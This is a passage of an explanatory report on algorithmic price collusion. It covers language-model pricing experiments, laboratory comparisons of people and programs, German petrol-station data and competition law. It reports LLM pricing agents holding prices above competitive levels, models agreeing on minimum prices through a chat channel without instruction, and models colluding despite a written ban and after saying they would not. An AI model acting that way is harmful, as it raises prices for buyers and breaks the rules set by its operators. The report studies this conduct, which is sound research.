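The 37.1 percent figure also depends on the starting point. In the fair market, the platform puts the best product first and gives it a badge, so the assistant's biases steer it towards the right choice. The formula gives quality so little weight that, with the published numbers, an assistant free of all these biases would choose almost at random and achieve a surplus of about 0.14. That is less than the 0.191 that consumers get after the exploitation, and less than half of the 0.303 in the fair market. The simulation therefore shows the platform's power over a suggestible assistant more than it shows how much the biases themselves harm buyers.

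## What language models do when they set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested how language models set prices against rivals that respond, which questions about gambles and shopping lists don't show. Most later work on this question starts from their experiment, which they have since repeated with a newer model.

### Two sellers and GPT-4

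They use the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. A separate copy of GPT-4 sets each seller's price. In each of a run's 300 rounds, the model receives its instructions, the cost of a unit, the most any customer would pay, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 rounds. The researchers don't tell it how demand works or that its rival is a program. Because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, it also writes down plans and insights, which it gets back in the next round. The two copies can communicate only through prices.

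Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it could price well without a competitor. It found the best price in all three test runs, while four other models of the time never did. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes after every round, it found the best price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept them.

Both prompts include instructions to make long-run profit the top priority and to explore different pricing strategies. The profit prompt adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the volume prompt adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each prompt 21 times and measured the last 50 rounds.

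Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the volume prompt, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the maximum. GPT-4 with the profit prompt also answered all 20 times that a lower price usually sells more, so the volume prompt did not add new information about demand.

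When one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the volume prompt, the first charged more but earned less. So a seller has no reason to want the profit prompt for its own model unless its rival uses it too.

A third version told the model that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69, perhaps because the instruction was vague. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives its agents a specific discount factor and finds that patient agents reach high prices while impatient ones price competitively.

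### Plans that mention price wars

To find out why prices stay high, Fish and colleagues examined the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. These sentences are more common with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether they affect its prices. They reset finished runs to an early round, erased the model's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose a price again. On average, the new price was 3.9 cents higher than the original. Inserting sentences about undercutting the rival instead lowered the price by 3.8 cents. The old notes were erased in both cases, so the difference of nearly 8 cents must come from the inserted sentences. This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices. But with the volume prompt, the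 average price is 22 cents above the competitive level, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of that gap.

The models' responses to price cuts are weaker than their plans suggest. With the profit prompt, when one seller's price is 10 cents lower, the other's is about 1 cent lower in the next round. If the first seller keeps its price down, the estimates imply that the other eventually comes down by about 2 cents. If both charge 1.80, each earns 0.327 a round. A seller that cuts to 1.70 earns 0.355 at first and still earns 0.345 after its rival has come down to 1.78, so at face value the punishment is too mild to deter the cut.

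Fish and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy, and responses to large price cuts may be harsher than the average. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would show directly whether they are. On the present evidence, the model seems to hold its price partly because it predicts retaliation that its rival would barely carry out.

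### Four developers' models in one market

Lee's experiment of October 2026 used the four-seller market and the cheapest model from each of four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. Each model received a shortened profit prompt, the history of only the last 20 rounds, and its own brief notes. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. In the table, a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

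| Models used by the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
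| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the possible gain from coordination, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent.

GPT sellers captured nothing, but they weren't competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that most buyers bought nothing, and in two runs prices drifted below cost. GPT's notes contain no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller moved last.

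Four of the Gemini runs also went wrong. All the sellers charged 3.00 in the first round and ended up stuck at that price, which the models' notes describe as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each seller earns 0.03 a round at 3.00. A seller that alone cut its price to 2.00 would earn 0.49, and even in a permanent price war at the competitive price it would earn 0.08. No threat of a price war could therefore make staying at 3.00 worthwhile, so this looks more like the error Q-learning programs make when they stop exploring too soon. The high price also hurts buyers, who on average were worse off in the Gemini-only and GPT-only markets than they would have been at the monopoly price.

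### Why the price leader earns least

Competing shops may well buy their software from different vendors, so the mixed markets are probably more realistic. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that different models coordinate less well with each other.

Which models took part seems to matter more. Gemini raised market prices when Lee combined it with Claude or DeepSeek. It always opens at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four, lowers its price over roughly the first 30 rounds, and then nearly stops adjusting. If its rivals also stop, prices stay where they are. DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.24 among themselves but 0.87 in markets they shared with Gemini.

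Gemini gained less from this than DeepSeek. In those markets, the two Gemini sellers ended at an average price of 1.85 and the two DeepSeek sellers at 1.79. At these prices, a Gemini seller would earn 0.167 a round and a DeepSeek seller 0.197, because the cheaper sellers attract more buyers. The difference is a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. If both Gemini sellers also charged 1.79, each would earn 0.178.

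After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when the two shared a market. In theories of price leadership, the firm that holds the price up likewise loses customers to firms that charge a little less. Gemini therefore earned the least of the three models that colluded, although it did the most to raise prices. GPT earned even less because it adjusted at the wrong times and ended up too expensive just after its rivals had cut their prices.

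Most of the mixing effects are uncertain. Lee compared seven mixed markets, so some could look unusual by chance. After Lee corrected for this, only the market with all four models still differed significantly from the single-model average, and only on one of two tests. Half of that market's runs ended near the competitive price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* likewise finds that language models do not sustain high prices against Q-learning programs.

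### A learned disposition and its rivals

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. If training sets this tendency, it acts like an inductive bias about prices, because two models given the same sales records will choose different prices. Cao and Hu (2026) use a similar idea in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, a theoretical model with a "propensity parameter" that describes a language model's internal bias towards recommending high prices.

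The best evidence for this reading comes from the first round, when the models have no records to learn from. Gemini opened at 3.00 all 220 times and Claude at 2.50 all 220 times. These prices can only come from the models and their instructions. The instructions may matter, since Lee allowed prices from 0 to 5 and Claude's price is exactly the midpoint. Raising the upper limit to 8 would show whether Claude still opens at 2.50 or moves to the new midpoint.

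However, opening prices don't explain where prices end up. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, higher than Claude, but DeepSeek-only markets ended 40 cents lower than Claude-only markets. The models also differ in how they respond to their rivals. In rounds 2 to 30, DeepSeek changed its price 77 percent of the time and Claude 27 percent. DeepSeek sellers often undercut each other by a cent at a time until they neared the competitive price.

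Concern about price wars doesn't explain the differences between models either. DeepSeek's notes mention price wars in 53 percent of rounds and Claude's in 4 percent, although Claude kept prices much higher. DeepSeek may mention price wars so often because it is often in one. Gemini and Claude write more about cooperation and coordination, which appear in about half of their notes. That could reflect an assumption about how rivals will behave, which would be an inductive bias, or a preference for cooperating, which would be closer to a goal. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Lee treats the notes only as description.

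All of Lee's models received the same instructions, so differences in wording can't explain why their prices differed. But wording can change the prices a given model sets. Garra (2026) repeated the original two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices were again higher with the profit prompt, ending above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs, compared with 29 percent with the volume prompt. The average price with the volume prompt was below the competitive level, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 1.69 with the same prompt. Prices therefore depend on both the model and the wording, and a ranking of models under one prompt might not hold under another.

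The way a firm connects a model to its shop also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that see the full price history and set one price each round can keep prices high. Other agents receive a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, choose how often to charge each possible price. When two of these agents compete, they charge high prices less often after an attempt at a high price fails, and prices move towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But a tendency to keep prices high that disappears when the firm changes the setup is weaker than Lee's phrase "a property of the model" suggests.

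Training seems to give each model a starting point and a tendency to respond to rivals in a certain way. These work like a soft inductive bias, which instructions and data can partly override. Fish and colleagues consider it an open question what in the training causes the concern about price wars. They suggest that models may learn collusive pricing from published research and court cases about collusion.

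### Stronger models and longer runs

Limited ability could explain some of Lee's results. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning never determined what its prices were earning, and a more capable model would presumably identify 3.00 as too high. If high prices came only from such failures, stronger models should not produce them.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, at a high level of reasoning. With the profit prompt, prices averaged 1.79, still above the competitive level. The collusion index, based on profits, was about 0.43. It would have been 0.89 if both sellers had charged 1.79 in every run, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers. GPT-5.2 therefore captured less of the possible gain than GPT-4, which had come close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt.

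Bagaria, Wai and colleagues report the opposite result in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, using the same kind of market and the same profit prompt. They ran GPT-4o and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, eight times each, with 3,000 rounds per run. Prices generally fell to the competitive level. o3-mini reached it in 500 to 700 rounds, while GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it by the end. They suggest that smarter models adjust to their rivals faster and therefore compete sooner.

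The two findings may be compatible, because the runs with GPT-5.2 stopped after 300 rounds and high prices could still have fallen later. But a shop that changes its prices once a day would take almost two years to go through 700 rounds, and its customers would pay the higher prices in the meantime. More rounds would probably not have lowered prices in Lee's markets. A pilot with 300 rounds gave almost the same results as 200, because prices in most markets without GPT had stopped changing early.

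Lee's ranking of developers is unlikely to hold for their larger models. GPT-5 nano's prices drifted aimlessly and overshot the monopoly price, while GPT-5.2's average price was between the competitive and monopoly levels. Lee also expects the ranking to change as developers release new models. The general finding that the same instructions produce very different prices with different models is better supported. Fish and colleagues report that their follow-up study found that several Claude and Gemini models tend to set high prices, to varying degrees.

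None of these experiments includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. No one has yet tested whether a single large model can keep prices high across a whole market, as Gemini's small model seemed to do.

### Telling models not to collude

When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would collude, it answered that it would not and called collusion illegal and unethical. In their experiment, however, the same family of models kept prices high. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, without any instruction to collude.

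*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a written ban reduces collusion. Two firms each make two products and decide how much of each to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each specialises in one product and faces little competition. The researchers rate each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more specialised and concentrated production is than under normal competition.

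The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the models only had to maximise profit. In the second, the instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions "may be monitored for anticompetitive patterns". In the third, a separate program monitored the market and penalised firms that showed signs of dividing it. The penalties started with a warning, then took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and could end with suspension from the market. The table gives the average rating when both firms used the same model, and the average over all runs, including those with two different models.

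| Condition | Grok-4 Fast | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.20 | 2.93 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 2.40 | 3.60 | 2.73 | 3.02 |
| Fines and suspensions | 1.53 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.82 |

The ban made almost no difference on average. Collusion fell with Grok and rose with GPT-5 Mini, but each of these figures comes from only 15 runs, so chance may explain much of both changes. Outside enforcement reduced collusion for every model and every mixed pair. The share of severe cases was 50 percent without a rule, 44 percent with the ban and 6 percent with enforcement.

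Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. Breaking the written ban cost the firms nothing, but a penalty deters collusion if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain. For example, if dividing the market adds 300 dollars to a firm's profit each round and the program detects this half the time, the penalty must be at least 600 dollars.

The fines may not account for the whole effect, though. The notices announcing them also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying lowers the collusion rating. The written ban told models not to specialise, but it didn't repeat that advice every round with an update on their status. A fairer comparison would include the same notices without fines.

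Garra's price-setting experiment also supports the explanation based on incentives, but it offers more evidence that written rules can help. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, though not to the competitive level. Reducing a colluding firm's profit by the damages it could expect to pay worked better, bringing prices close to that level even with the profit prompt. Letting a third seller enter at random had the strongest effect.

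These results qualify the claim by Ezrachi and Stucke and by Mehra that programs are harder to deter because they don't fear penalties. The vague warning about monitoring in the written ban did little, consistent with this claim. But a program trying to maximise profit can respond to a fine without feeling fear, as long as the fine reduces its profit.

In the experiments, that happened within a few rounds and the model received the result. A real fine for price-fixing usually comes years later, and the company pays it. The pricing model would have no information about the fine unless the company had included its expected cost in the model's goal from the start.

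## Whether programs coordinate more than people do

If Ezrachi and Stucke are right that freedom from human bias stabilises high prices, programs should charge more than people in the same market. Economists have found in laboratory experiments that they do in some markets. That alone doesn't show that the absence of bias is the reason, because programs also react faster than people and stick to a rule once they have it, and several of them may share the same learning error.

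### The same market with people and with programs

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people and Q-learning programs set prices in the same market. Two or three sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit, will pay at most 4, and buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. After each round, the game has a 95 percent chance of continuing, so people have about as much reason to care about later profit as programs with a discount factor of 0.95. Each person played three games, each against new opponents.

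| Sellers | People, first game | People, third game | Programs, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, programs charged far more than people, even when Werner let people play six games. With three sellers, programs charged more than beginners, but the difference had disappeared by the third game. At least in that market, people's low prices came from inexperience. A session took only about half an hour, so inexperience would be unlikely to keep professional pricing managers' prices low.

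The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because Werner measured their prices when they were matched with the programs they had trained with, while people faced strangers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that high prices often collapse when programs from different training sessions are matched.

Playing against familiar partners probably doesn't explain the whole result for two sellers, though. Werner also looked for the programs a careful firm would choose, which earn well in many situations and are hard to exploit. With two sellers, the best 100 programs had all learned the same win-stay-lose-shift strategy, with 4 as the high price and 1 as the punishment. Two such programs could keep prices high even if they had not trained together. With three sellers, only about a quarter of the best 100 had learned this strategy, and many of the others had learned punishments that suited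 only their training partners.

### Markets shared by people and programs

Werner then took the best program, stopped it from learning any further, and had people compete with it.

| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
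| Three programs | 2.26 |

Replacing one of two people with a program made no significant difference to the price. Replacing one of three seems to have lowered it, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). So a seller without human biases does not raise prices by itself.

The program's strategy determines how a profit-seeking person should respond. In a market with one program, a person who always charges 4 earns 120 a round. Charging 3 while the program charges 4 wins all the buyers and earns 180, but the program then punishes the person by charging 1. If the person also charges 1 in that round, each earns 30, the program returns to 4, and the person can undercut it again. This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, so always charging 4 is more profitable.

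With two programs and one person, charging 4 earns only 80 because three sellers share the buyers. The cycle earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, an average of 100, so undercutting earns more here.

Werner estimates that in the last game, 61 percent of people who faced one program always charged 4 and 29 percent used the undercutting cycle. Of those who faced two programs, 48 percent always charged 4, although undercutting would have earned them more. When people failed to maximise profit, they therefore lowered prices in the market with one program and raised them in the market with two. This weakens the premise that human failings often bring prices down, because their effect depends on whether the most profitable response to rivals is a high price.

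Prices were lowest with two people and one program. To reach a lasting high price, both people had to charge 4 in the same round as the program, and most pairs never did. Werner contrasts this result with an earlier experiment by Normann and Sternberg, in which a program that played tit-for-tat raised prices in a market with two people. A program's strategy seems to matter more than the fact that it is a program.

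### When people choose whether to delegate

Werner decided who would use a program in these experiments, but in real firms managers make that decision. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used the same two-seller market and program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, but let people choose whether to use the program. They assigned 100 people to each of three conditions and had everyone play five games. In the baseline, people set their own prices. In the outsourcing condition, they could let the program set all their prices for a whole game. In the recommendation condition, they could ask the program for a suggested price in every round and override it.

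Everyone had practised against the program beforehand. People who could use it also saw how much it had earned in Werner's experiment.

| Condition | Average price, first game | Average price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Outsourcing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendation | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Between 45 and 86 percent of people used the program, depending on the condition and the game. Use was 29 percentage points higher on average when people could override the program, and it declined over the five games in both conditions. By the last game, people without access to the program charged significantly more than people in either condition with access.

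This is surprising because two people who both outsourced always charged the monopoly price. Outsourcing also earned more on average whatever the other seller did, as these profits per round show:

| | Rival outsources | Rival sets own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller outsources | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets own prices | 95 | 50 |

The undercutting cycle explains much of the decline. People who set their own prices used it in 35 percent of the markets they shared with a program, and only 27 percent of them consistently charged 4. The cycle costs the undercutter 15 a round compared with charging 4, but it costs the program's owner far more. Owners who faced it earned an average of 21 a round, compared with 90 for owners in the other mixed markets. After such a game, an owner might well decide to set their own prices.

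Normann and colleagues think that many undercutters wanted to beat their opponent even if they earned less themselves, because the instructions and practice rounds had already shown these players that undercutting was unprofitable. Error probably played a part too. The researchers cite an experiment by Duffy and others in which people undercut a robot too often, even though they knew its strategy and no other person lost money.

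In the recommendation condition, people often overrode the program's advice. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that performs better. Here, people showed it more by rejecting particular recommendations than by declining to use the program. When the program recommended the punishment price of 1, people charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases. This prolonged the punishment phase, because the program returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 or both have charged 4. One punishment phase lasted 21 rounds. When the program recommended 4, people often charged less.

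The program followed the same strategy, which had no human bias, in both conditions. Two sellers who used it charged 4 when they had to obey it and about 2.5 when they could override it. The people who chose it may have differed between conditions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that commitment matters a great deal for keeping prices high.

Human failings lowered prices here, as Ezrachi and Stucke's argument assumes, but partly by discouraging people from using the program. A firm could avoid some of this by forbidding its staff to override the software. It can't stop a rival's manager from undercutting it, although a program that kept learning might find a better response than returning to 4 every other round.

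### How much one independent seller can lower prices

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) presents a theoretical model of markets where some sellers use pricing programs and others set prices by hand. $N$ sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest gets all the buyers. At first, all of them use programs, and no seller would gain by changing its own program's strategy. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand. The model assumes that this person meets the no-regret standard, which means doing about as well in the long run as the best single price would have done.

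The main result follows in a few steps if the sellers were sharing a monopoly profit of 1 equally. Each earned $1/N$, and because the arrangement was stable, the person can't earn more than that after leaving it. Now take any price $p$. If all rivals charged more than $p$ in over $1/(Np)$ of the rounds, the person could have earned more than $1/N$ by always charging $p$, and would regret not having done so. This limits how often rivals can charge high prices. Adding up the limits for all values of $p$ gives

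$$\text{average price} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N} + \int_{1/N}^{1} \frac{1}{Np}\,dp \;=\; \frac{1 + \ln N}{N}$$

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If $M$ sellers set prices by hand, the average price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the programs do. This bound is 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five.

There are two important exceptions. A single departure may change little if the seller who leaves was earning much more than the others. Prices can also stay close to the monopoly level, however many sellers there are, if the remaining programs have information about who has left and adopt new strategies based on it.

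The no-regret assumption implies that people are more aggressive than many of them were in the laboratory. A person without regret would have to undercut a program that charges 4 in every round, yet 61 percent of the people who faced one program in Werner's experiment always charged 4. The theory better fits the people who did undercut. In this model, a competent independent seller is enough to bring prices down, without any cognitive bias.

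### People and language models with the same tools

Comparisons between people and programs usually mix differences in judgment with differences in speed and commitment. Hillenbrand and colleagues avoid this by having people write pricing rules in advance. Participants chose a starting price, a response to being the cheapest seller and a response to being undercut, using a dashboard like those sold to online shops. Their rules then competed for 50 rounds, during which nobody could change them.

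The researchers gave language models the same task. Reasoning models produced substantially higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning produced low prices. The difference came from the rules themselves, not from speed or commitment, because a computer carried out everyone's rules in the same way. Many reasoning models chose tit-for-tat, while the other models more often chose to undercut.

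This is some of the better evidence that a program's judgment can raise prices. It is less clear that the judgment is better because it is free of human bias. People's own prices were highest when the dashboard offered them a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, so some of them may not have thought of one themselves. Tit-for-tat is a famous strategy that probably appears many times in language models' training data, and it works especially well when the rival has chosen it too.

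### Petrol stations in Germany

Data from real markets are harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. Its data cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to the trade press, pricing software based on artificial intelligence became widely available to German stations in 2017.

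The researchers didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour. For each station, they found the week in which each of three measures shifted most sharply: the number of price changes per day, the average size of those changes, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. If at least two of these shifts fell within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

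Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, since a station with an unusually good manager might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters often subsidise new technology and train station owners to use it, so a brand's encouragement may lead a station to adopt for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

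They measured the effect on margins, the retail price without value-added tax minus the wholesale price:

| Stations in the same postcode area | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent |

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Around the same time, stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive of the two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

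The size of the estimate has varied between versions of the study. Assad initially reported a rise of 28 percent when two stations both adopt. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption, including how strongly prices respond to the weather and to the cost of crude oil. That version counted only about 20 percent of stations as adopters and found a rise of almost 40 percent in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent for such markets. The pattern has held up, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published it in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

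The greatest weakness is that the researchers never saw the software. A trade magazine reported that a2i Systems, a Danish supplier, was offering its product in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there. A new manager or a new policy at headquarters could also make a station change its prices more often and respond faster. If a brand introduced software and a less aggressive pricing policy at the same time, the brand-based comparison could not separate their effects. It is also not known whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. Sharing a supplier could make coordination easier.

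### Higher prices from speed alone

A fast program can raise prices even if nobody colludes or makes a mistake. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so only early on Sundays. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

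The earlier example with two sellers, in which each sells $10 - 2p + r$ units, shows how speed can produce this. Both charge 3.33 and earn 22.2 if they set prices at the same time. Now suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other responds immediately with whatever price earns it the most. If the slow seller charges $r$, the fast one will charge

$$p = \frac{10 + r}{4}$$

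The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price, the fast seller will too, so a cut will win few customers. If it raises its price, the fast seller will raise its own by less, so the slow seller will lose fewer customers than before. Its best price is therefore 3.57, and the fast seller responds with 3.39. The slow seller now earns 22.3 and the fast one 23.0, both more than before. Neither is punishing the other, and a perfectly rational human manager in the slow firm would choose the same price.

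Brown and MacKay fit a model to the retailers' prices and market shares and estimate that differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent compared with simultaneous price-setting. These estimates depend on the model being right. Slower retailers might also charge more because their customers compare prices less often, which would produce similar price gaps even if speed had no effect.

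MacKay has since extended the argument. WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026) reports on a study he led, which concludes that a single firm with a quick, reactive program could lead its competitors to raise their prices. The German results don't fit this well, because margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted. The possible causes of higher prices lead to roughly these predictions for petrol stations:

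| Cause | Station without rivals | One of two adopts | Both adopt | When margins rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgment of demand | Rise | Rise | Rise | Soon |
| Speed or commitment | No change | Rise | Rise | Soon |
| Learned threats | No change | Little change | Rise | After learning |
| Shared learning error | No change | Little change | Rise | After learning |
| Finding in Germany | No change | No change | Rise | After about a year |

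If the software had mainly corrected managers' errors about demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. Fast responses may have helped by making undercutting less profitable, but they don't explain the year-long delay. Learned threats and a shared learning error are better explanations. Brown and MacKay add that the German result could also arise if both stations committed to pricing rules that react to each other's prices.

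The immediate matching of price cuts is evidence of threats, since programs like those studied by Baek and colleagues don't use rivals' prices and so couldn't respond this way. But as the work on Q-learning showed, matching a rival's cuts doesn't prove that no profitable deviations remain, and nobody can check whether any do without the stations' programs.

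## What the dispute means for competition law

If two American petrol stations each bought their own pricing software without contacting the other, as the German ones seem to have done, their higher margins would probably be lawful. American law punishes sellers for agreeing to raise prices, but it doesn't punish them just for charging high prices.

### Why American law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (2026) explains that a seller that sees a rival raise its price and decides alone to do the same has not broken this law, because it has made no contract and joined no conspiracy. Sethi gives an example from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, where drivers paid on average 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. A lawsuit accused four of the island's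 nine petrol stations of fixing prices, but the stations won because nobody could show that they had agreed on anything.

Courts accept this result partly because they have no good remedy. A judge could order the stations to hide their prices, which would hurt drivers, or set the prices, which judges are poorly equipped to do. Ordering a seller to ignore its rivals would not work either, because a seller with few rivals has to expect them to respond. If one of three equal sellers doubles its sales, it takes half of each rival's customers, compared with about 1 percent in a market of 100 equal sellers.

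An unlawful agreement is also hard to prove, because rivals' prices can rise together when their costs do. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", which Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* describes as signs of coordination rather than independent decisions. In one case, an estate agent in Washington told competitors at a private dinner that he would raise his commission from 6 to 7 percent and did not care what they did. Several did the same, and a court treated this as an unlawful agreement, although nobody had promised anything.

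Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that the law's emphasis on communication makes sense only for human sellers. Economists define collusion by the sellers' strategies. Investigators can't observe a manager's strategy directly, so what managers say to each other is the best available evidence of it. When a program sets the prices, investigators can find its strategy by reading or running its code.

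The rule also rests on the assumption that sellers rarely manage to collude without talking. The Supreme Court has compared tacit collusion to a minuet that is very hard to perform. Werner's experiments weaken this assumption for markets with two sellers, but not for markets with three. In the two-seller markets, trained programs kept prices far higher than people did. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, urges courts to give up such assumptions and find tacit agreements more readily.

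The rule does not depend on whether a seller has cognitive biases. A manager who keeps prices high by careful calculation is as legally safe as one who does so out of habit, so proof that programs lack loss aversion would not change the outcome in court. Harrington concludes that collusion by self-learning programs is lawful at present. He imagines two managers who each buy a learning program without knowing that the other has one. Neither manager can predict what the programs will do, so there is no "meeting of minds" even if the programs collude.

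Tacit collusion is lawful in Europe too. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms and "concerted practices", a looser term for coordination. But *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) cites a 2017 European Union statement to the OECD that a producer may take its competitors' present and foreseeable conduct into account when it changes its prices. A 2023 OECD paper suggested widening the definitions of "agreement" and "concerted practice" to cover harmful algorithms.

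### Where the law stands in late 2026

Most of the court cases concern software that competitors share. Plaintiffs usually allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the software company is the hub and its clients are the spokes. They must also prove a "rim", an understanding among the clients.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the plaintiffs sued hotels that all used Cendyn's pricing program, GuestRev. The program combines a hotel's private records with its rivals' public prices to calculate room rates, which take effect unless the hotel overrides them. Cendyn has said that its clients accept 90 percent of these rates. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. It found that a licence for pricing software does not in itself restrain trade. According to Sethi, the appeals court also treated the hotels' separate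 decisions to buy the same software as mere parallel conduct, even if each expected its rivals to buy it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026, so it remains binding only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

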